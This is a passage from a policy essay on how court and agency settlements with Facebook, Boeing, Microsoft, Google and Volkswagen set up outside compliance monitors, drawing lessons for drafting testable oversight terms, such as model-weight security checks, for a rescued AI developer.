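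Judge Timothy Kelly approved the deal in April 2020, nine months after the filing. In *United States v. Facebook*, he called the alleged conduct stunning and took seriously the criticism that the remedy was too weak. But a judge reviewing a government settlement asks only whether it is fair, reasonable and in the public interest, and Kelly gave considerable weight to the government's judgment. He considered the critics' broader doubts about privacy law a matter for Congress.

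Kelly's order required Facebook to pay the penalty and accept a revised FTC order. The new privacy duties are in the FTC's order, not the court's, as Kelly later confirmed, so if Facebook breaches them it faces civil penalties under section 5(l) rather than contempt.

### The repairs in the 2020 order

The revised order runs for twenty years and addresses most of the weaknesses that critics had found in the old one.

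**Independent testing.** The assessor must base its conclusions on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely "primarily" on what Facebook's managers say. This directly addresses the problem with attestation, although "primarily" leaves room to argue about how much reliance is too much. The order also forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor. The privacy program now covers WhatsApp and Instagram, so the company can't leave either out of the assessment.

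**Approval and removal.** The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor. Under the old order, its staff mainly responded to a weak report by writing to Facebook for clarification. Facebook still pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient that FTC approval alone doesn't remove.

**A privacy committee of the board.** Independent directors sit on this committee, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. The assessor reports to them every quarter, so the assessor's findings have an audience inside the company, though this doesn't make them more accurate. The directors also approve the compliance officers who run the privacy program, and only they can dismiss those officers. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, therefore can't fire an officer for reporting problems.

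**Personal certifications.** Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. A false certification exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties. The strength of this threat depends on the term they are certifying. A statement that no app received friends' data after a given date is either true or false, whereas it would be much harder to prove that an executive lied about a program being adequate.

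**Incidents affecting 500 or more users.** When someone compromises the data of at least 500 users, Facebook must document the incident and its response, and send the record to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering the incident. This is probably the best-drafted of the five repairs, since it specifies a threshold, a deadline and the recipients. If it had applied in December 2015, the FTC would probably have learned about Cambridge Analytica by the end of January 2016, more than two years before the public did. However, the 30 days start only at discovery, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report.

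The order also has many narrower terms. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launching it, and write down its decisions. It may not use phone numbers it collected for a security feature for advertising. It must encrypt passwords and regularly scan its systems for any stored in readable form. A competent engineer with access could check the last two in a few days. To monitor compliance, the FTC can also demand documents and sworn testimony from the company.

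### The first assessment and the 2023 allegations

The first assessment under the new order covered October 25, 2020 to April 22, 2021. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two parties who disagree about it.

Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, gave the company's account in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021). Protti wrote that the key foundations of an effective program were in place, "even if some are still developing", and that the assessor had recognized the company's cooperation and large investments. Protti also listed three areas for improvement: giving the central privacy team a stronger and more independent oversight role, having staff evaluate risks and document their work more consistently, and automating more of the company's safeguards. Protti considered these findings normal for a young and complex program.

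The FTC drew a much harsher conclusion from the same assessment. It said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses that together presented "substantial risks to the public". The public version of its decision blacks out the number of gaps and the parts of the program they affected, so an outside reader can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

The assessor did at least report weaknesses, whereas PwC had given Facebook a favorable opinion in 2017, which is some evidence that the new terms worked. But Facebook had just rebuilt its program, and the order required the assessor to identify gaps, so independent testing may not be the only reason the assessor reported weaknesses.

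In May 2023 the FTC issued an order to show cause, its formal notice that it intended to change the 2020 order. It alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had failed to establish an effective privacy program. It also made two narrower allegations: that some apps kept receiving users' nonpublic information after 90 days without use, though Meta had told users this access would end, and that Messenger Kids, a messaging product for children, let children communicate with people their parents had not approved.

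The proposed changes would strictly limit how Meta uses data from children and teenagers. They would also bar Meta from releasing any new or changed product until an assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program complied fully and had no material gaps. This would let the assessor veto releases, and anyone drafting safety terms for an AI developer might want to give the developer's monitor the same power. But because the company's entire release schedule would depend on whether gaps were "material", that word would become the most contested in the order.

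Meta denies the allegations. In its heavily redacted, 847-page formal reply, Meta (2024) argued that it had "More Than Satisfied Every Requirement" of the order's section on the privacy program. It called the FTC's preliminary findings inaccurate or incomplete, and went to court to contest the agency's power to reopen the order. It also points to its spending on privacy, which by early 2025 it put at more than $8 billion since 2019.

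Eight billion dollars is a large sum even for Meta, which makes it harder to argue that the company ignored the order. The spending doesn't settle whether the program is effective, since an expensive program can still have serious gaps. The dispute over inactive apps is easier to resolve, because Meta's records should show which apps received data after day 90.

### The states' settlement and the New Mexico judgment

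In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks, which Meta denied. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Roughly another $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules.

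Many of the terms are easy to test. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Meta must, by default, limit users under 18 to two hours a day and lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide the number of likes on minors' posts. A researcher with a test account could check most of this in a day. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set level of accuracy.

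An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the choice of auditor. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and communications, question staff, and take concerns to the committee without going through Meta. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

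Access to raw data is a clear improvement on the PwC assessments. An auditor who can see how long individual accounts stay active doesn't need a manager's statement that the two-hour limit works. The settlement's own duties are binding, which makes the non-binding recommendations less of a problem. An auditor who finds teenagers online at 3 a.m. has evidence of a breach, whether or not Meta follows the auditor's advice. The judge signed the deal as a consent judgment the day the parties announced it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the states can take that evidence to court.

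Confidentiality is a more serious weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. If the six offices lose interest or accept a weak audit, parents and researchers will have little way to find out. The PwC reports had much the same problem, and only a scandal and a series of information requests exposed their limits.

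Even so, whistleblowers and other observers consider the auditor a key part of the deal, Swift (2026) reported for MLex. That same month, New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion in a separate child safety suit against Meta, according to EPIC. Swift reported that the New Mexico court order has no comparable way to enforce compliance.

New Mexico won a second, much larger case over privacy. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions. The subjects included data privacy and the outside investigation of app developers that Facebook commissioned after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers* (Picchi, 2026) reported that the case stemmed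 from the quiz app, which had taken data from roughly 87 million profiles.

The sum is five times the FTC's penalty, and it goes to a single state, though an appeal could still reduce or overturn it. The judgment shows that a jury can decide whether a company told the truth on 26 particular occasions without having to define a reasonable privacy program. It doesn't show that an FTC order would produce similar sums, since New Mexico was not enforcing one. The verdict came eight years after the scandal, which is too slow for a safety condition meant to stop a dangerous release.

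Some of the lies concerned an outside investigation, which should also worry anyone relying on a monitor. A company can use an outsider's work to reassure the public, and if the outsider's report is secret, nobody can check whether it supports what the company says.

### Rewriting one vague term

Suppose a rescued AI developer has promised to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. A drafter following the 2012 order might write:

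> The company shall maintain reasonable safeguards against the theft of its model weights.

The company's lawyers could defend almost any level of security under this wording. A monitor would probably end up reviewing the company's own list of safeguards, as PwC did. Here is a version that an outsider could test, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> No one may copy model weights off the company's approved servers unless two officers named in the annex have approved the copy in writing. At least once every three months, without warning, the monitor shall choose at random 20 staff accounts with access to the weights. From each account, the monitor shall try to copy a dummy file, of the same size and format as the weights, to an outside computer. Every attempt must fail, and the company's security team must report each attempt to the monitor within one hour. The monitor shall send the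 results to the government and the company at the same time. Each successful copy and each late report is a separate breach.

This applies Gray's password example to model weights. The monitor tries to break the rule instead of reading the policy. If three of the 20 attempts succeed, the company has broken it three times, and neither side needs an expert to testify about what is reasonable. An executive who certifies compliance is certifying a fact. The company can't choose which accounts the monitor tests or edit the results before the government sees them.

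With the narrower wording, the company might become very good at stopping the kind of attack used in the test while neglecting other routes, such as an attack through a supplier. The numbers will also go out of date, so the monitor should be able to propose changes for the government to approve.

It therefore makes sense to keep the general promise of reasonable safeguards while relying on the specific terms for most enforcement. The FTC's 2012 order had no specific rule against leniency toward app developers who brought in revenue, perhaps because nobody had thought of it. In 2019 the vague duty to maintain a reasonable program still let the government challenge that practice.

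## Deciding who appoints the monitor: Boeing

Even a precise term does little good if the outsider who checks compliance would rather not find a breach, so it matters who picks that person. Between 2021 and 2025, the DOJ made three deals with Boeing over the same fraud charge. Under the first, Boeing monitored its own compliance. The second would have required a monitor chosen by the DOJ, but a judge rejected the deal. The third lets Boeing propose its own consultant.

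### The 2021 agreement and self-reporting

The charge followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's input. The DOJ accused two of Boeing's technical pilots of misleading Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials about the software. Those officials decided how much training airline pilots needed before flying the MAX. Boeing saved about $243.6 million by avoiding a requirement for simulator training.

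In January 2021 the DOJ charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a three-year DPA on the same day. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* explains why the department did not require a monitor. In the department's view, few employees had taken part in the deception and senior managers had not helped them. Other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA about the software's expanded role. Boeing had also started to improve its compliance program and promised to report on it.

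Boeing therefore tested its own program, met DOJ officials at least every three months and sent them three written reports over the term. The DOJ could comment on Boeing's plans for each review and decided any dispute about them. But it had nobody of its own inside the company, and the reports were confidential.

Families of the crash victims asked the court to add an independent monitor, and Judge Reed O'Connor refused in February 2023, Compliance Week reported. He found that the DOJ had violated the families' right to be consulted before it made the deal, but held that he had no authority to change its terms.

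### The door plug and the breach finding

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the work. The DPA's term ended two days after the accident, and Boeing's final report to the DOJ had been due about four weeks before it.

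The DPA gave the DOJ six months after the term ended to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises. Without that period, prosecutors would have had two days to react. In May 2024 the DOJ told the court that Boeing had violated the agreement, and it gave itself until July 7 to say what it would do next, Fortune (2024) reported.

The DOJ's finding concerned Boeing's compliance program, not the missing bolts. According to an attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing had improved the program considerably but had not extended it far enough into manufacturing and quality control. One example was out-of-sequence work, where workers fix a missed or faulty step at a later stage of assembly. This makes defects more likely and can mean removing parts that are already in place. In safety assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing identified out-of-sequence work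 as a risk that could lead it to deliver unsafe planes. The DOJ said senior executives still gave priority to moving planes through the factory. Boeing's compliance department took no part in those assessments, so it never considered whether poor factory records might lead the company to make false statements to the FAA.

Boeing thus knew about this risk during the three years it was reporting on itself. Its reports are secret, so it is unclear whether it told the DOJ. Either self-reporting failed to reveal an important problem, or the DOJ knew and took no public action until a panel fell off a plane. Boeing hinted in court that it had grounds to dispute the breach finding, but no court has ruled on it. The DPA let the DOJ alone decide whether Boeing had breached the agreement.

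### The monitor in the 2024 plea deal

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years of probation and accept a monitor. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) laid out how the DOJ would choose one:

1. The DOJ publishes a call for applications. Candidates have 14 days to submit their qualifications, team, testing methods and rates.
2. The DOJ picks six candidates. Each meets Boeing, which can argue that a candidate is unsuitable.
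3. Boeing may strike one of the six.
4. The DOJ chooses from the remaining five, with a vote by its monitor selection committee and approval from the deputy attorney general's office.
5. The DOJ gives the judge the name in a sealed filing and confirms the appointment ten days later.

Candidates had to disclose any past work for Boeing, its competitors, its customers or the victims' families, and to promise not to work for Boeing for three years afterward. The monitor's annual report would be confidential, but the monitor would also file a public summary.

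The judge had almost no part in this. The DOJ told him in its covering report that it would go ahead if he raised no concerns within the ten days, but the agreement itself did not provide for him to object. His power over Boeing's conduct was limited too. Boeing would violate its probation if it failed to hire a monitor, but not if it hired one and ignored the monitor's advice, which only the DOJ could act on.

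The DOJ defended this arrangement by citing its experience with monitors, and said the arrangement would spare the court's probation office the work. The families replied that the DOJ had already overseen Boeing for three years without getting it to comply. They wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the monitor's reports. Boeing did not address either point, but argued that the monitor should limit itself to preventing fraud and not interfere with the FAA.

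### Judge O'Connor's rejection

O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, 2024. Much of his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024) concerns one sentence in the deal, which required the DOJ to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". The DOJ told him it would choose on merit alone, and that diversity included professional background, such as never having worked at the DOJ. But it also said its use of "diversity" was generally consistent with a 2021 executive order whose definition included race. O'Connor was not convinced that the DOJ would ignore race, and held that the sentence made the deal contrary to the public interest.

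He objected on similar grounds to Boeing's right to strike one candidate. The company had published targets for raising the share of Black employees, and he was concerned that it would consider race in choosing whom to strike. In a later ruling he called the strike a veto over the government's choice. That overstates Boeing's power, since it could remove only one of six people the DOJ had already approved.

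His other ground was that the deal shut out the court. He reasoned that if hiring a monitor was a proper condition of probation, following the monitor's recommendations was too. He also thought it fair to conclude that the DOJ's own attempt to make Boeing comply had failed. This objection is much stronger than the one about diversity, because under the deal the judge would have put Boeing on probation but could not have acted if it disregarded the monitor who was there to reform it.

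But O'Connor could only accept or reject the whole deal. He couldn't strike out the diversity sentence, make the monitor's advice binding or appoint someone himself. His rejection released Boeing from its promise to plead guilty and sent both sides back to negotiate. Donald Trump returned to office during those talks and ended the federal diversity programs that had troubled the judge. Fortune (2025) concluded that the delay worked in Boeing's favor. By late May 2025 the two sides had dropped both the guilty plea and the monitor. The DOJ had also adopted a policy that month making it less likely to require monitors, so the rejection may not be the only reason Boeing avoided one.

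### The consultant in the 2025 agreement

The NPA of May 29, 2025 kept the plea deal's remaining fine of $243.6 million and its requirement that Boeing invest $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. It added $444.5 million for the victims' families, whose compensation the judge would have decided under the plea deal. It also required Boeing to retain an "independent compliance consultant" instead of the monitor.

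| | 2021 DPA | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 NPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the program | Boeing | The monitor | Boeing, while the consultant observes and assists |
| Who picks the outsider | No outsider | The DOJ, after Boeing strikes one of six | Boeing proposes one person and the DOJ approves |
| Who decides on the outsider's advice | No outsider | The DOJ oversees Boeing's response | Boeing, which must give the DOJ its reasons for refusing |
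| What the public sees | Nothing | A yearly summary | Nothing, unless the DOJ decides otherwise |
| Term | Three years | Three years | Two years |

The DOJ can reject Boeing's candidate only for failing one of three requirements. The candidate must have experience with fraud law and corporate compliance programs, must promise not to work for Boeing for two years after the agreement ends, and must have no "ongoing" interest in the company. Because only ongoing interests are barred, a lawyer who finished a job for Boeing the month before could apparently qualify. The plea deal would at least have made candidates disclose such work.

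The consultant does have some independence after being hired. If the consultant believes someone at Boeing has committed a crime, the consultant must report it to the DOJ and not to Boeing. The same normally applies to possible misconduct by senior managers. The consultant must also tell the DOJ if Boeing withholds information without good reason, and Boeing may not retaliate.

However, the NPA bars the consultant from reviewing the substance of Boeing's design, engineering and manufacturing decisions, since that review remains the FAA's job. The consultant can examine whether Boeing has a system for keeping honest factory records, but not whether workers assembled a particular plane correctly. The monitor in the plea deal would have had a similar focus on fraud. Neither would have had the job of checking the bolts on a door plug, so it is far from certain that a monitor appointed in 2021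 would have prevented the blowout.

The DOJ defended the NPA by arguing that Boeing had made meaningful progress since the breach and that the FAA had watched the company more closely since January 2024. It also argued that a trial was risky, whereas a settlement would bring immediate benefits and end a long case. Some families supported the deal. Boeing (2025) stressed in its brief to the appeals court that the consultant was independent and would report directly to the government. It added that the executive branch, not judges, decides whether to prosecute.

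### The dismissal and the families' appeal

An NPA doesn't need a judge's approval, but the DOJ needed O'Connor's permission to drop the charge it had filed in 2021. He granted it on November 6, 2025, in the same court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), though he disagreed with most of the DOJ's reasons.

The DOJ had told O'Connor in 2024 that Boeing needed a monitor because it could not reform itself. Now, he wrote, Boeing would fix its culture "by retaining a consultant of its own choosing". He agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He called the DOJ's concern about losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession. The DOJ pointed out that a jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots. O'Connor answered that the pilot had argued he was a scapegoat for wider failures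 at Boeing, which if anything supported the case against the company.

He still had to grant the request. Under the appeals court's precedents, a judge can refuse to let prosecutors drop a charge only if they acted in bad faith, for instance by taking a bribe, or gave no real reasons. Refusing would also have achieved little, because the DOJ had already signed the NPA and promised in it not to prosecute Boeing even if the judge said no.

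The families asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, to overturn the result. Paul Cassell, one of their lawyers, pointed out on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor had essentially agreed with many of their factual objections. Three judges heard the case on February 5, 2026, and ruled against the families on March 31.

In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the DOJ had consulted the families sufficiently about the NPA, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. It declined to consider the complaint that the DOJ had negotiated the 2021 DPA without the families' knowledge, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave companies a "mootness" loophole, according to *737 Max Families Ask Full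 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026). The full court refused on May 22, according to the Justice Department's public case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

The Fifth Circuit held that the DOJ could still charge Boeing again if the company broke the NPA. The families had feared that too much time had passed. But the DOJ alone decides whether Boeing has broken the agreement and whether to prosecute, so the families cannot make it act.

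### What has happened since the dismissal

The two-year term began when Boeing retained the consultant or when the parties signed the NPA, whichever came later, so it can't normally end before late May 2027. The DOJ can extend it by up to a year if Boeing falls short, or end it early if circumstances change. The consultant must give the DOJ one report within a year of starting and another near the end of the term. The NPA does not require anyone to publish either report or the consultant's name.

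This leaves outsiders with little evidence on whether the consultant is doing any good. Payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin in September 2026 (Ryan, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026). The NPA divides the fund equally among the estates of the 346 victims, or about $1.28 million each. Boeing also paid the FAA a US$3.1 million fine in 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). The FAA proposed the fine for conduct between September 2023 and February 2024, before the NPA existed, so it is not evidence against the consultant.

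### How much the method of selection matters

An example shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose 20 qualified candidates are ranked from 1, the strictest, to 20, the most lenient, and everyone knows the ranking. The company always wants the most lenient monitor it can get. The government may want the strictest, or it may want a lenient one too.

| Method | Result if the government wants a strict monitor | Result if the government also wants a lenient one |
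|---|---|---|
| Company proposes one, government checks qualifications (2025 NPA) | 20 | 20 |
| Company proposes three, government picks | 18 | 20 |
| Government proposes six, company strikes one (2024 plea deal) | 2 | 20 |
| Each side names one member of a panel, and those two name a third | 1, 20 and someone near the middle | 18, 19 and 20 |
| Court appoints | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

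Letting the company propose three names barely helps, because it can propose its three favorites. The DOJ used this method in the 2021 DPA to choose who would distribute money to the families, a job in which Boeing had less to gain from leniency. The strike in the plea deal is a small concession by the government, which still gets its second choice, and it gives the company some protection against a candidate with a grudge.

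Real candidates don't come with a known ranking, and a strict monitor may be less competent than a lenient one. But the last column shows a real danger, because every method except court appointment depends on the government wanting a strict monitor. The DOJ's attitude to Boeing changed within a year, and a Treasury still waiting for an AI developer to repay would have its own reason to be lenient.

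The families' proposal is attractive because a judge has no loan to recover and stays in office when an administration changes. But a judge may know little about the company's technology and would probably rely on candidates suggested by the two sides. The court also needs a case in front of it, which an ordinary rescue contract or an NPA doesn't provide.

### Technical committees at Microsoft and Google

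The 2002 judgment in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft used a three-person technical committee to monitor compliance. Microsoft's obligations included letting rivals license the protocols (communication rules) that Windows computers used to exchange information with Microsoft's servers. The federal and state governments together named one committee member, Microsoft named another, and those two chose the third. The court then appointed all three.

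All three had to be experts in software design and programming, and none could have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year. Each side could object to the other's choice only for failing to meet the requirements. The committee could hire staff, interview employees and read Microsoft's source code, at Microsoft's expense.

The committee's engineers tested Microsoft's technical documents by trying to build working software from them. They found so many errors that Microsoft agreed in 2006 to rewrite much of the material. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007 but stayed in force until May 2011, partly because of the problems with the documents. Microsoft had helped choose the committee, but the committee still found serious faults, probably because its engineers could test whether the documents worked.

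The Microsoft judgment had one serious weakness, which was that the government could not use the committee's findings in court or call its members as witnesses. If Microsoft had disputed a finding, the government would have had to prove the fault again with its own evidence. This rule may have made Microsoft more open with the committee, but a drafter who wants quick enforcement should leave it out.

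Judge Amit Mehta's 2025 judgment against Google over its search monopoly also provides for a technical committee. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which raises questions about privacy and security that most lawyers could not answer alone. The committee is to have expertise in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data security.

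Boeing's consultant needs experience in fraud law and compliance programs but none in building aircraft. That may be enough for a job that excludes engineering, but it would not be enough for a monitor who has to try copying model weights off a server or judge whether a developer ran a safety test properly. Engineers who can do this are scarce, and many have recently worked for an AI developer. Microsoft's one-year rule would exclude some of the best of them, though a shorter ban would increase the risk of choosing someone who still has friends at the company or owns its shares.

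A three-person panel could ease this problem by combining an engineer from the industry with members who have never worked in it. If a rescued developer names one member, the FTC or a state attorney general, rather than the Treasury, should name the government's member.

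## Giving access, setting the work and judging the result: Volkswagen

Whoever appoints a monitor must also decide what the monitor examines, what the company has to hand over and what standard is used to judge the final result. Volkswagen's monitorship ran from 2017 to 2020 under published rules, and the company received a certification at the end.

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, software that detected official emissions tests and switched off some pollution controls when no test was running. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

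The obstruction charge matters for access because a monitor can't assume that the files are complete at a company whose employees have deleted documents. In the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that, in the weeks before it confessed to regulators in September 2015, a company lawyer warned engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and recommended that they check what they had. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi then deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them.

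### Thompson's two jobs

The government picked Larry D. Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, as monitor from three candidates proposed by Volkswagen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. He started in June 2017, and Volkswagen could not employ him or his firm for two years after he finished.

The plea agreement made Thompson the monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), which settled the government's civil claims, also made him the auditor, as did a parallel decree with California.

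| | Monitor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Criminal plea agreement | Civil consent decrees |
| Question to answer | Is the program against fraud and environmental violations reasonably designed and implemented? | Has Volkswagen done the specific things the decree lists? |
| Companies covered | Volkswagen AG and its subsidiaries, except Porsche | Volkswagen AG, Audi and two US subsidiaries |
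| Reports | Confidential | Annual and public, without business secrets |
| Final product | A certification | A finding on each year's compliance |

As auditor, Thompson could check Volkswagen against a list of specific requirements in the federal decree, such as separating the staff who certify cars from those who develop them and running a whistleblower hotline. His job as monitor was harder because he had to judge whether a whole program was "reasonably designed", the same kind of wording that made Facebook's 2012 order so hard to enforce.

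The environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond supplied Thompson with a deputy monitor for emissions and more than 20 lawyers and staff over the three years, according to its *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete*.

### From work plan to certification

The plea agreement set out the monitor's work in stages:

1. **Work plan.** Within 60 days of starting, the monitor writes a plan for the first review, including a request for documents. Volkswagen and the DOJ have 30 days to comment, and the DOJ settles any dispute.
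2. **Review.** Within 120 days of starting, the monitor begins to read documents, watch procedures at sample sites, interview staff and test the compliance program.
3. **Report.** The monitor has 150 days from the start of the review to send findings and recommendations to Volkswagen's management board and the DOJ at the same time.
4. **Recommendations.** Volkswagen has 150 days to adopt all of them. It can object within 60 days that one is too costly, impractical or otherwise inadvisable, but it must then propose another way to reach the same goal.
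5. **Follow-up.** The monitor repeats the cycle at least twice, with somewhat shorter deadlines.
6. **Certification.** At least 60 days before the term ends, the monitor reports on what the company has fixed and whether the repairs are likely to last. At least 30 days before the end, the monitor certifies whether the program meets the standard.

The process is slow enough that 14 months of a 36-month term could pass before Volkswagen had to change anything at the monitor's request. Thompson delivered his first report on March 30, 2018, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. That was about when it was due, and the company then had until late August to carry out his recommendations. He delivered his next two reports in February and November 2019.

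Thompson's recommendations had some force but were less binding than orders. If Volkswagen disagreed with him, it did not have to act on the disputed point until the DOJ had considered it, but the DOJ could count an unreasonable refusal as a failure to comply. Thompson therefore had more power than Boeing's consultant, whose advice Boeing can reject as long as it gives reasons.

The agreement also limited how much Thompson had to find out for himself. He could rely on Volkswagen's own audits and tests if he trusted their quality, and he wasn't expected to cover every business line or market. He was to use company information where possible to understand the original fraud, and he could not conduct his own inquiry into it. This avoided repeating the prosecutors' investigation. But a monitor who doesn't know exactly how engineers hid a defeat device for years may find it harder to judge whether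 new controls would prevent a similar fraud.

If Thompson found a new defeat device, or a false statement to US authorities about a car, he normally had to tell Volkswagen's lawyers or compliance staff at once. The agreement encouraged him to tell only the DOJ if the problem threatened health or the environment, or involved senior managers or obstruction of justice. Once he believed that a violation had actually occurred, he had to report it to the DOJ alone, which would help decide when the company found out, so that no one could delete the evidence first.

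### The dispute over withheld documents

Thompson had wide access on paper. Volkswagen had to make available any documents, facilities and employees he reasonably requested within his mandate, and use its best efforts to do the same for former employees and suppliers. The exception was legal privilege, which protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers and the material they prepare for lawsuits.

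Volkswagen used that exception often enough for Thompson to complain in public. In his first audit report, published on August 27, 2018, he wrote that he had raised the company's redactions "on numerous occasions" and disagreed with some of them. He warned that the two sides had to settle the matter before the next annual report if he was to do his job effectively, according to the Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal*. Volkswagen promised to improve and to discuss the subject with him more often, as quoted in DW's *VW auditor* (2018).

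Volkswagen had a legitimate reason to be careful about giving Thompson privileged documents. Investors and customers were suing it in several countries, and a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it from its opponents. Thompson counted as an outsider because the plea agreement stated that he was not Volkswagen's lawyer. But privilege also covered some of the most useful evidence, since a company lawyer had prompted the deletions in 2015.

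Thompson could not force Volkswagen to hand anything over. Under the plea agreement, he could make the company send the DOJ a written description of what it was withholding and why, and the DOJ could then decide whether to ask again. The civil decree added tiny fines. After a formal notice, Volkswagen had 30 days to comply or contest it. It would then owe $1,000 a day for 15 days, $5,000 a day for the next 15 and $10,000 a day after that. Shutting Thompson out for a full year would have cost $3.14 million, about 0.1 percent of the criminal fine.

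Thompson later completed two more audits and certified the company, so he presumably got enough of what he wanted. He also had to publish reports as auditor, an advantage most monitors lack. The public learned of the dispute only through those reports, because his reports as monitor were confidential.

A better agreement would name someone to decide such disputes quickly. A retired judge, for example, could read the document and rule within two weeks. The agreement could also provide that showing a document to the monitor does not waive privilege against anyone else, although courts don't always honor such terms.

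### The three audit reports and the extension

The 60-page audit report from 2018 listed two violations of the settlement. Volkswagen had left required questions about its integrity campaign out of a staff survey, and it had not notified California officials before starting certain vehicle tests. Both violations were minor, and Volkswagen had found and reported them itself. This suggests that the company was checking its own conduct, but it is weaker evidence of how much Thompson's team could find without the company's help.

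That November, halfway through the three-year term, Thompson described the next stage in a video message to a car industry conference. His team had reviewed thousands of pages and interviewed hundreds of people, according to Shalal (2018), in *Still a 'lot of work to do' for VW after diesel scandal*. The team would now start testing whether the new procedures worked.

The second audit report appeared on September 4, 2019. Volkswagen's annual report for that year gives the date but none of the findings, which Thompson later included in his third report.

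Six weeks later Volkswagen announced that his term as monitor would run 90 days longer, until September 2020. Its management board had voted unanimously to request the extension. Hiltrud Werner, the board member responsible for integrity and legal affairs, said in Volkswagen's statement that the company had more than 100 processes to evaluate, and that the aim was "getting it right – not just getting it done".

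Volkswagen may have asked for more supervision because it was committed to the program, but it also had a lot to lose by refusing. If Thompson had been unable to certify the program on time, the DOJ could have declared that Volkswagen had failed its obligations and extended the agreement by up to a year. Ninety extra days were a small burden to accept to avoid that. Whatever Volkswagen's motive, the certification deadline put pressure on the company that the fines for blocking access did not.

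Thompson issued the third audit report in June 2020. According to Volkswagen, the report found no new violations and concluded that the company had met its obligations under the decrees. Thompson certified the compliance program that September. "Volkswagen is a better organization today than it was three years ago", he said in Volkswagen's closing statement, adding that success would take "continued vigilance".

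### Porsche's exclusion

Neither of Thompson's jobs covered Porsche, although Porsche belonged to the Volkswagen group, was a defendant in the civil case and had sold some of the cars with the illegal software. The monitor's mandate states the exclusion twice and gives no reason for it.

A separate section of the U.S. Department of Justice decree required Porsche to reorganize its testing, train its staff, and hire an outside firm to test one car a year on public roads. But Porsche's head of internal audit reported on its progress, and no independent auditor checked those reports. This was much like Boeing's self-reporting under its 2021 agreement.

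In 2022 Porsche and Volkswagen agreed to pay at least $80 million to settle lawsuits over about 500,000 gasoline-powered Porsches. Owners alleged that Porsche had altered test cars to make them appear cleaner and more fuel-efficient than the cars it sold. The lawsuits covered model years 2005 to 2020, so some of the cars went on sale while Thompson was working elsewhere in the group. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations. Nobody had assigned an outsider to look for such alterations, though a monitor might have missed them too.

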